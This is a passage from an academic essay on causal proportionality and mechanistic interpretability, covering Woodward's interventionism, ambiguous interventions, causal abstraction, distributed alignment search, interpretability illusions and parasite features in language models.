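In 2010 Woodward restated the idea for variables, which can take more than two values. He proposed that the description of the cause should convey accurate information about when each alternative state of the effect would occur. It should convey only that information, so that different values of the cause go with different values of the effect. The variable red/not-red meets both conditions. Scarlet/not-scarlet fails the first, because it implies that a crimson target would have stopped the pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade fails the second, because changing scarlet to crimson makes no difference to the pecking. Woodward concluded only that citing the scarlet colour makes for a worse explanation, not that it is false to call it a cause.

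### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall noticed that these comparisons leave out a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable conveys only accurate information and each of its values goes with a different outcome. It therefore satisfies Woodward's definition as well as red/not-red does, even though it is more fine-grained. For any event that depends on something, one can describe the actual cause in as much detail as one likes and pair it with an equally detailed state that would have changed the outcome. So the definition can't justify preferring the higher level.

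The obvious repair is to require the variable's values to cover every way the effect, or its absence, could come about. Franklin-Hall calls this exhaustivity, and she suspects that defenders of proportionality already had it in mind. The scarlet/cyan variable fails this requirement because it leaves out crimson, green and every other shade.

But the repaired rule can favor variables that are too broad. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. We can then define a variable with the values "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". The repaired rule ranks this variable above red/not-red because it covers more possibilities and still matches the pecking exactly. Yet it conveys very little about why Sophie pecked on this occasion.

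Explanations in real science have the same structure. An ecologist may explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes the year before. No ecologist would think it better to say that there was a rise in foxes, or a flood, or an influx of hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, or anything else that could have reduced the population. By the repaired rule, however, this long list would be the better explanation.

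Woodward also values stability, which might favor a return to a lower-level variable. A causal relation is stable if it would continue to hold when background conditions changed. Red targets work only in adequate light, and the smell of food may need moving air to carry it. The long "or" variable depends on all such conditions together, so it is less stable than red/not-red. The best explanation might balance coverage against stability.

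Franklin-Hall replies that one can build the conditions into the variable, which becomes "a red target in adequate light with the optic nerve intact, or food with enough moving air, or …". Background changes then cannot disturb the relation, because every relevant condition is part of the variable. This variable fully satisfies proportionality, exhaustivity and stability, but it amounts to "whatever would make the pigeon peck". Molière mocked doctors who explained opium's effects by its power to cause sleep. Franklin-Hall remarks that, if interventionists are right, part of what was wrong with that explanation is that it "said too much".

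She concludes that interventionists need to restrict which variables they admit. They could require variables to stand for natural properties, as David Lewis did for causes. But Woodward wants a theory without metaphysical commitments, and if philosophers take the natural properties from current science, they have only described what scientists already do. John Campbell has suggested preferring variables that people can manipulate, but this would hardly narrow the choice for a neural network, where an experimenter can set any activation to any value.

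Both halves of the objection matter for interpretability. An analyst who contrasts two hand-picked activations, as with scarlet and cyan, can get a clear result that holds for almost no others. But a label general enough to cover every input that activates a latent may explain nothing.

### Replies

Blanchard (2020) argues in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that interventionists can prefer red to scarlet/cyan without going on to prefer the long list. The red/not-red explanation is strictly more informative than the scarlet/cyan one. It contains everything the scarlet/cyan explanation does, because changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red. It also covers green and purple targets, and it shows that a change to crimson would have made no difference.

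The long list adds one piece of information about interventions but loses another, so it is not strictly more informative than red/not-red, and an interventionist need not rank it higher. It implies that Sophie would not have pecked if nobody had shown her red, fed her, tickled her or stimulated her brain. But it leaves open whether taking away the red would have been enough to stop her, since it doesn't rule out that she pecked because of the tickling.

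McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, instead rules out scarlet/cyan before the comparison begins. She requires a variable's values to cover all the possibilities open in the context and to exclude one another. Scarlet/cyan would be acceptable near a factory that made paint chips in only those two colours, but not where the target could be any colour. The second requirement also gives a reason to put red and tickling in separate variables, because both can happen at once. The drawback of this reply is that which cause is proportional depends on what the investigator treats as possible.

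Woodward accepted that his definition was inadequate and replaced it. In *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018), proportionality favours whichever variable more fully represents how the effect depends on its causes, so it favours red/not-red over scarlet/cyan. Blanchard points out that the new version drops the requirement that different values of the cause go with different outcomes. Woodward dropped it because of a case from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y depends on a number X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X was in fact 3, "Y is 6 because X is 3" seems a perfectly good explanation, and "Y is 6 because X is 3 or 22" is no improvement.

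Without that clause, proportionality no longer counts against a variable that lists every shade, since such a variable represents the dependence in full. Woodward therefore needed another justification for coarse descriptions, and he introduced conditional irrelevance. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan would stop the pecking, so the exact shade matters when considered on its own. But once an intervention has fixed whether the target is red, any further change of shade consistent with that makes no difference to the pecking, so the shade is conditionally irrelevant.

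Conditional irrelevance is more demanding than multiple realisability, which requires only that different lower-level states can produce the same higher-level one. It requires that no variation among those states affects the outcome. It is also relative to a particular outcome, so the shade would still matter to a person whose task was to name it. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to cases where the higher-level facts make only some of the underlying details irrelevant.

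Woodward also answers the worry that the most detailed explanation will always be the best because it answers the most questions. He holds that an explanation must show how the outcome depends on its causes. Even if fundamental physics implies everything about the stock market, pointing this out does not explain a crash. This answer has less force for neural networks, because anyone with the weights can compute the result of any single intervention by running the model. Still, a million separate results do not show the pattern of dependence. A short description can replace them without losing anything relevant to the outcome when the details it omits are conditionally irrelevant.

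### Ambiguous interventions

Where the underlying details do matter, it may be impossible to give one correct answer about the effect of setting the coarse variable. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. Researchers find that total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend lowering it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is made up of two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The example uses these probabilities:

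| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a patient with high total cholesterol can lower it to medium either by reducing LDL, which cuts the probability of heart disease from 0.3 to 0.1, or by reducing HDL, which raises that probability to 0.8. Lowering total cholesterol then has no single effect on heart disease. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous because setting total cholesterol does not determine the levels of the underlying causes, LDL and HDL.

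Observing more patients would not help. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other. About 61 per cent of people with medium cholesterol therefore have heart disease, which matches the rate under neither treatment. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem either, because it would measure only the effect of whichever drug the researchers used. The results would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range of effects, assigning probabilities to the underlying states, or admitting that one can't tell.

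Overlooking ambiguity can also hide real effects. The example includes another disease, which depends only on HDL and has a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Changing total cholesterol by changing HDL therefore has a large effect on this disease, but a standard method of causal inference that assumes unambiguous interventions will yield the conclusion that changing total cholesterol has no effect on it.

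An ambiguous intervention can still have a determinate effect. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, regardless of which component is responsible for a medium total. Setting the total then has a determinate effect on heart disease, but its effect on the other disease is still indeterminate. So whether a category is safe to intervene on depends on both the category and the effect in question.

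The second version requires two different mixtures to give exactly the same probability, which would be an unlikely coincidence unless something explained it. Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that such coincidences do not occur, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow for determinate coarse variables. In a neural network, there can be a good reason for the equality. If a later neuron receives only the dot product of an activation with its own weights, it responds identically to all activations with the same dot product. But other neurons apply different weights to the same activation, so the network's final output may still differ.

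### The coarsest variable with determinate effects

Fang and Zhang use determinacy to rebuild the theory of proportionality. Let x be a fully detailed state, and write p(Y | do(x)) for the probability of each value of Y when someone sets x. A value of a coarse variable corresponds to a set of such states. Setting it has a determinate effect if every state in the set gives the same probabilities for Y. Fang and Zhang propose that the proportional variable is the coarsest one whose values all have determinate effects. We can construct it by putting two states in the same group exactly when

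p(Y | do(x₁)) = p(Y | do(x₂)) for every value of Y.

They argue that determinacy is the natural counterpart of Yablo's "enough for" when causation is described in terms of probabilities and interventions. For Sophie, the possible hues form a circle from 0 to 360 degrees. Every hue in the red part makes her peck and no other hue does, so the hues fall into two groups, red and not-red.

The proposal also better explains what is wrong with scarlet/not-scarlet. "Not-scarlet" is too general, which is a more serious fault than the usual complaint that "scarlet" is too specific. Not-scarlet includes both crimson, which makes Sophie peck, and cyan, which doesn't, so an instruction to make the target not-scarlet doesn't determine whether she will peck.

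Scarlet/cyan and red/not-red both have determinate effects, but Fang and Zhang prefer red/not-red, the coarser variable, because claims about it entail the finer ones. If every red hue has one effect and every non-red hue has another, then changing any red hue to any non-red hue changes the effect. The claim about red therefore entails the claim about scarlet and cyan, one about crimson and amber, and countless others, but none of these entails the claim about red. Blanchard and Woodward made similar points about information, but Fang and Zhang derive theirs from a general theorem.

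Their answer to the problem of tickling is less satisfying. They say that proportionality is relative to a space of possibilities chosen by the investigator. If only the colour can vary, red/not-red is the proportional variable. If the space includes tickling, they accept that "red or tickled" is more proportional. They also reject Blanchard's attempt to treat the two cases differently, which relied partly on the fact that scarlet excludes other shades whereas red does not exclude tickling. One can redefine the variable as "red, or tickled without red", so that its possibilities also exclude each other. But the redefined variable still leaves open whether removing the red alone would have stopped the pecking, which is the information Blanchard said was missing.

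So Franklin-Hall is right that the formal rules do not determine a level until somebody has decided what can vary. That decision is less arbitrary for a neural network than for a pigeon, because the possible activations at a given layer form a well-defined space. But a researcher must still decide whether to include activations the network would never produce by itself.

Fang and Zhang also limit their claim to simple statements that one variable causes another. They accept that a more complex explanation may include useful details of the mechanism that have no counterpart at the higher level. Their account therefore does not settle Buckner's complaint that functional kinds leave the mechanism out.

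### Observed patterns and set patterns

The method of grouping states by their effects comes from computer science. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) sought to identify which features of an image cause a behaviour, starting with only pixels. Their main example involves two hidden coin tosses. If the first comes up heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second does, a horizontal bar. The behaviour becomes more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and also when the first coin comes up heads.

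Both bars are equally good predictors of the behaviour. But someone who paints a horizontal bar into the image makes the behaviour more likely, whereas someone who paints in a vertical bar does not, because the paint does not change the coin. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate. In general, let i be an image, T the behaviour and h the hidden conditions that may influence both. Then:

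P(T | i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) · P(h | i) when someone observes the image

P(T | man(i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) · P(h) when someone sets it

The only difference is in the last term. An image that arose naturally is evidence about the hidden conditions, but one that an experimenter imposed is not.

These formulas give two ways of sorting images into classes. The observational partition puts two images in the same class if the behaviour is equally probable after observing either of them. The causal partition puts them in the same class if the behaviour is equally probable after setting the image to either of them. By the causal coarsening theorem, almost all probability models of this form that produce a given observational partition also produce a causal partition that is a coarsening of it, meaning that it may merge observational classes but does not split any.

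"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. Chalupka and colleagues construct some exceptions. An exception occurs only when two images have different effects when someone sets them, but the influence of the hidden conditions exactly cancels this difference when someone only observes them. The proof shows that this would require the probabilities to satisfy an additional polynomial equation, which almost all combinations of values do not.

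The theorem can save much experimental work because researchers can sort images into classes by observation, intervene on one image from each class, and merge the classes that have the same effect. But it applies to exact probabilities, and researchers have only estimates, so a near-cancellation could mislead them as badly as an exact one. The exceptions to the theorem have measure zero, but this does not guarantee that they will be rare among trained networks, because training does not choose probabilities at random.

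In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) extended the method to cases where researchers do not know in advance which effect to look for. They simulated 100 brain cells responding to 10,000 images. A horizontal bar made one group of cells fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same group fire in a steady rhythm with the same probability. The remaining cells fired in a separate rhythm half the time, whatever the image. The algorithm grouped images by their estimated effects, and recordings by how likely each image was to produce them. It found the correct classes and ignored the irrelevant rhythm.

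Sorting the recordings by similarity would have split each true class in two, depending on whether the irrelevant rhythm was present. Ereshefsky and Reydon found the same problem in phenetics. However, the simulation was an easy test, because the researchers had designed the causal structure and could choose images that would reveal it.

### An invented example with four activation patterns

This invented example shows how the two partitions would apply to a network. Suppose a layer can produce four activation patterns, a, b, c and d, and researchers want to know how they affect the probability of some output.

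| Pattern | Probability of the output when researchers set the pattern | Probability when they only observe it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The causal partition is {a, b}, {c, d}. The observational partition is {a}, {b}, {c, d}, so the causal partition is coarser, as the theorem leads us to expect. An operator who wants to produce the output can use either a or b, but one who only wants to predict it should distinguish them, because the output follows a more often.

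The output has one probability when researchers set pattern b and another when b arises naturally, because the prompt can also influence the output by other routes through the network. Suppose 80 per cent of prompts are ordinary and the rest are unusual, and b always leads to the output on ordinary prompts but does so only half the time on unusual ones. If researchers set b on all prompts, the probability of the output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. But if only 40 per cent of b's natural occurrences are on ordinary prompts, observers will find a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

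The causal partition also has the weakness that it depends on the mixture of prompts. If a leads to the output with probability 0.9 on both types of prompt, then a and b are equivalent only for this mixture. In a system that received only unusual prompts, setting a would still give 0.9 while setting b would give 0.5, so they would no longer belong in the same category. A causal category can therefore have determinate effects on one set of prompts without being stable when the prompts change.

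Suppose an analyst groups a with c, perhaps because both occur on text about cooking. The category {a, c} may predict very well which inputs are about cooking. But setting the variable to this category gives the output with probability 0.9 if the experimenter uses a, and 0.1 if they use c. A procedure that mixes the two can give any probability in between.

If the analyst compares {a, c} with {b, d} and chooses evenly between the two states in each group, both averages are 0.5, and the category will seem to have no effect. Shapiro and Sober described a case like this in 2007 and concluded that a coarse variable can fail to make a difference even when the states underlying it do. Fang and Zhang object that the case shows only that one way of setting the variable makes no difference. Always choosing a from the first group and d from the second would make a large difference.

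### What intervention demands of a taxonomy

A taxonomy meant for intervention can group states only if setting any of them has the same effect. It may be finer than the causal partition, in which case the operator makes some unnecessary distinctions but can still rely on each category. If it groups states with different effects, the operator can't predict what will happen from the category alone.

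To show that the members of a category have the same effect, researchers have to set several different members and compare the results. It isn't enough that the category is easy to recognise or that its members occur before the same output. Repeating an intervention with one member gives a more precise estimate only for that member. Averages can also mislead, as they do in the comparison of {a, c} with {b, d}, so researchers should report how much the effect varies within the category. Measured effects can't be expected to be exactly equal, but the variation has to be small enough for the intended use.

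The alternative to the category needs the same scrutiny, because "the feature is off" may be as ambiguous as "the target is not scarlet". Ablating a component by setting it to zero puts the network into a different state from setting it to its average value, and may change the output differently. A claim about what a feature does is therefore incomplete without a description of what replaces the feature.

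A category also needs a stated effect and range of contexts. Total cholesterol could be a good variable for heart disease but a bad one for another disease, and patterns a and b were interchangeable for only one mixture of prompts. A taxonomy meant to support intervention in general would need categories whose members had the same effect on every output of interest, across every type of prompt the model might receive. Each added output or context makes more differences between states relevant, so the categories will tend to become finer. Cao argued something close to this about brains, but in artificial networks researchers can measure how quickly it happens.

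## When a network implements a higher-level variable

Fang and Zhang's rule identifies one coarse cause of one effect, but explaining how a network performs a task usually takes several variables that influence one another. The theory of causal abstraction specifies when a simple causal model with such variables is true of a more complicated system. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this theory to answer the older philosophical question of what it takes for a brain or machine to implement a computation.

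### Two causal models of one system

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. We run the model by setting the inputs and applying the rules in order, and we intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a constant.

The main example in Geiger and colleagues is a logic circuit of the kind engineers design, not a set of components inside a network. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if they differ, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The circuit therefore tests whether the two pairs have the same relation, either both equal or both different. Psychologists give people and animals the same task with shapes and faces because it requires comparing relations, not only objects. Humans and chimpanzees can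 do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each neuron. Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. An exact transformation from L to H is a pair of translations, where τ turns states of L into states of H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H, such that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state into the simple model's terms. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. If the two sides are always equal, the simple model correctly answers every "what if" question that ω covers.

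A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable X in the simple model has a set of low-level variables, Π_X, and a map π_X from their joint values to values of X. These sets do not overlap, and the simple model can leave out some low-level variables. Usually several low-level states correspond to the same value of X, so X is a coarse variable like "red" or "total cholesterol".

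### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that implements the logic circuit. Its neurons use the function ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. From inputs x₁ to x₄ it computes a first hidden layer h, a second hidden layer k and an output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

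y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

B₁ corresponds to the pair h₁ and h₂, and is 1 if they are equal. B₂ corresponds in the same way to h₃ and h₄. C is 1 if y is zero or less. Nothing in the logic circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

With inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it differs. If exactly one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no match". If both differ, the last two terms bring the sum down to −1.98, so y is 0, which means "match". If neither differs, every term is zero and y is again 0.

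An interchange intervention tests whether h₁ and h₂ implement B₁. Suppose the base input is (1, 0, 1, 0), in which the two values in each pair differ. We run the network on a source input whose first two values are equal, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), and copy the values of h₁ and h₂ from that run into the base run.

| | Base input (1, 0, 1, 0) | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
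| Second hidden layer | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Output y | 0 (match) | 0.01 (no match) |
| Logic circuit | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 |

The network's output changes exactly as the logic circuit's does when someone sets B₁ to 1.

This small network also meets the requirement that interventions be unambiguous. Two states of the hidden units, (1, 0) and (0, 1), correspond to "the first pair differs", but the next layer responds only to their sum, so an experimenter can use either one. This holds only for states that some input can produce. If an experimenter set both h₁ and h₂ to 5, their equality would suggest B₁ = 1, yet the next layer would respond as if the first pair were very different. If the second pair stayed as in the base input, the network would output "match" where the logic circuit gives "no match". Geiger and colleagues exclude such cases by leaving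 the maps undefined for states that never arise.

### Scoring a proposed mapping

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's. The network above has sixteen possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of base and source. Swapping h₁ and h₂ gives the right output for all of them, so the accuracy is 100 per cent.

Suppose an analyst wrongly proposes that h₁ alone corresponds to B₁. Swapping only h₁ gives the right output in 176 of the 256 cases, or 69 per cent. Swapping nothing gives 50 per cent, because the source's first pair has the same relation as the base's in half the cases. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and an intermediate score may reflect a mapping that is only partly right.

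Trained networks rarely reach 100 per cent. A more complicated model that reproduced the network's mistakes would score higher, but Geiger and colleagues do not think it would always explain more. If a network treats two unequal items as equal and then gives the wrong answer, we would naturally say that it misrepresents them. Under a model whose rules included that error, it would no longer count as a mistake. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it, which would add a third condition to Freiesleben's two.

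### Variables spread over many neurons

In networks trained on the matching task, researchers could not find sets of neurons corresponding to B₁ and B₂, because each variable was spread over overlapping combinations of neurons. But they found the variables after rotating the activation space, which replaces the neuron axes with new perpendicular axes.

Distributed alignment search is the standard method for finding a suitable rotation. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure, it rotates the base and source activations, copies the chosen part from source to base, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs agree with the simple model's as often as possible. When the chosen part is a single direction v of length 1, the new activation is

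b + (s·v − b·v)v

where b and s are the base and source activations. The swap gives b the same component along v that s has and leaves everything else in b unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues call any reversible recoding of a model's variables a translation. On their account, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. Whether a system implements a computation therefore depends heavily on which translations one allows, as they show with a second logic circuit. Its variable D₁ tests whether A₁ and A₂ are equal, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁, and no variable compares A₃ with A₄. But if we let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, we recover the original circuit exactly. Interventions then become strange, because setting B₁ to 1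 now means fixing D₁ at 1 and also replacing D₂'s rule with one that depends only on A₃ and A₄.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the mapping, causal abstraction excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
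- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The first four are mild for large networks. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.

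Suppose a network solves the matching task with a lookup table. Each of the sixteen inputs produces its own activation pattern, in no particular order, and the later layers store the answer for each pattern. Nothing in this network compares A₁ with A₂, but a mapping can still succeed. It can decode each pattern into the input behind it and describe that input by B₁, A₁, A₃ and A₄, which identify it because A₂ follows from A₁ and B₁. Changing B₁ in this description and translating back gives the pattern for another input, whose first pair has the new relation. The network then looks up the right answer for that input, so the accuracy is 100 per cent.

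Roughly the same construction works in general. A sufficiently complicated mapping can compute any of the algorithm's variables from the activation, because each input has its own activation. The mapping can also send every combination of swapped values to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires, because at least one activation leads to each output.

To test whether such mappings can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the matching experiments with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the equality variables are no longer available there. With the more powerful mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even in untrained networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that copies the first item, accuracy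 stayed near 50 per cent under every mapping, and further experiments suggested that even the more powerful mapping was too weak.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, which requires a model to name the person who receives something. Mapping accuracy reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, although the theorem assumes that the network can do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. One- and two-layer mappings eventually reached perfect accuracy. Linear mappings came close only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress.

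The main difficulty for the question about kinds is that B₁ in the lookup network passes the intervention test even though the mapping, not the network, performs the comparison. Every swap has the determinate effect we would expect from the label "first pair equal". But a different mapping would have produced the variables of a different algorithm just as easily. So a determinate effect is necessary for a category that supports intervention, but it isn't sufficient evidence that the network uses the category. Finding the category in this network shows nothing about this network in particular if the method would have found it in any network.

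Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger form of arguments by Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 that, if sound, would make it trivially true that a physical object implements a program. The standard reply was that a real implementation must also have the right causal structure. The theorem shows that this reply is incomplete, because if the variables can be chosen freely, they can be chosen to have that structure too.

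### Allowing only linear mappings

The most popular response is to allow only linear mappings, which include rotations. One reason is that neurons work on weighted sums, so later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear mapping can extract. A linear mapping also has much less capacity to perform the task itself, which probably explains why its accuracy on Pythia rose only as the model learned.

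Sutter and colleagues found that pattern intuitively persuasive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linearity. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned some of it. Allowing only linear mappings also makes an assumption about how networks encode information, which researchers would like to investigate. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol's identity and its size encodes the symbol's position. An analyst who allowed only linear mappings would miss such variables.

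Linearity doesn't guarantee that the network uses the variable either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how swapping activations along a single direction can mislead. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input. On input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which is x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third transmits the input to the output.

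If the experimenter swaps along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped the third unit. The disconnected unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap uses that difference to change the dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the intervention creates a pathway that the network does not normally use.

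They believed they had found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on the indirect-object task. Distributed alignment search gave them a direction in one layer's neurons that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 per cent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the next weights, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Swapping the layer's entire activation didn't reduce the preference at all. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it, and still reduced it by 127.5 per cent after they removed the corresponding part.

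### Whether the illusions are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that activations vary with the input in many ways and some of that variation can fall in directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful description of how a network represents something may include an ignored part. To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ignored part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along the connected part alone moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify even this good direction as an illusion.

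That calculation leaves the connected part at its shortened length, but Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1. If we rescale the connected part to length 1, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit now passes. But the suspect direction passes too, because a network with one output has only one connected direction, and both directions reduce to it. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also note that the network's division into faithful, disconnected and dormant directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the suspect direction take the faithful one's place.

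The GPT-2 results are better evidence. Swapping along the suspect direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model gets the task right 91.6 per cent of the time, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the change in log-odds is a fairer measure, because several components contribute to the answer and three with effects of this size would reverse it. On either measure, the direction in the residual stream passed the test, while the direction in the layer's neurons mostly failed. It also seems unlikely that the layer normally passes on the order of the names, since replacing its whole activation has no similar effect on the answer. Makelov and colleagues concede that two parts of the layer might both carry the information and cancel each other out, but they doubt that this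 happens in layer after layer.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call a direction that someone could use to control the network's output but that the network itself does not use to produce it. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. That may satisfy an engineer who only wants to control the output. But a kind in Khalidi's sense has to be part of the causal process that produces the behaviour, and a dormant pathway is not part of that process until someone intervenes.

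### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe misleading mappings that can join two directions the network may actually use, without relying on ignored ones. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. If the mapping reads from the first and writes to the second, a swap will make it seem that the property controls the output. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, but a general linear mapping can use different ones, which makes this false result easier to produce. *Parasite Features* includes a proof that such a linear mapping exists whenever the inputs are well enough separated and clustered, and a similar proof for rotations under stricter conditions.

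In a deliberately absurd test, the researchers searched a Pythia model for a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man is" and "the woman are". No competent English model follows this rule, but they found a variable that behaved as if gender controlled the verb, using a rotation followed by a linear mapping of just two coordinates.

Their second case is more worrying because a researcher might believe it. Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and results from an interpretability benchmark suggested that it might compute whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the "carry" value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using only rotations found no variable that did this reliably. A search using the slightly more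 flexible mapping did find one, but two checks suggest that it is a parasite.

The researchers first moved activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the mapping had found, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. In a control case, agreement between a subject and its verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs. The researchers then removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing random planes left an average of 99.12 per cent. The fall is slightly larger than random planes usually caused, but far smaller than expected if the model depends on this variable to carry. Other components may have compensated for the loss, so the result is strong evidence but not proof that the model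 does not depend on it. The model may also represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

This weakens the claim that linear mappings are safe, and it avoids the dispute about ignored directions. The variable is now called spurious because the network does not connect its two halves. This lack of connection is harder to define than an ignored direction, and *Parasite Features* gives only sufficient conditions for it, such as that the two halves concern unrelated properties of the training data.

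*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) starts with an already established abstraction and examines which changes of representation preserve it. Researchers could use the answer to determine when two mappings are equivalent, but not which mapping to trust in the first place.

### Judging a mapping by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues would not exclude strange mappings by definition. If the only aim is to explain a fixed set of behaviours in one system, they accept any abstraction that gives perfect control, including the one that recovers B₂ from the second logic circuit. They agree that such a system implements the computation in a minimal sense, but argue that saying so does not always explain much.

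In practice researchers want more than this. They see only a small sample of what a system does, they want to know how it will behave after further training, and the tasks that interest them have no exact boundaries. Suppose a child can match pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If she uses the first logic circuit, she should also be able to match pairs of arrows once she can tell up arrows from down arrows, because the arrows can replace the faces without changing the rest of the procedure. If she has memorised the answers for faces, she will fail. A mapping based on how the system works should extend to the new cases, but there is no reason to expect a contrived one to do so.

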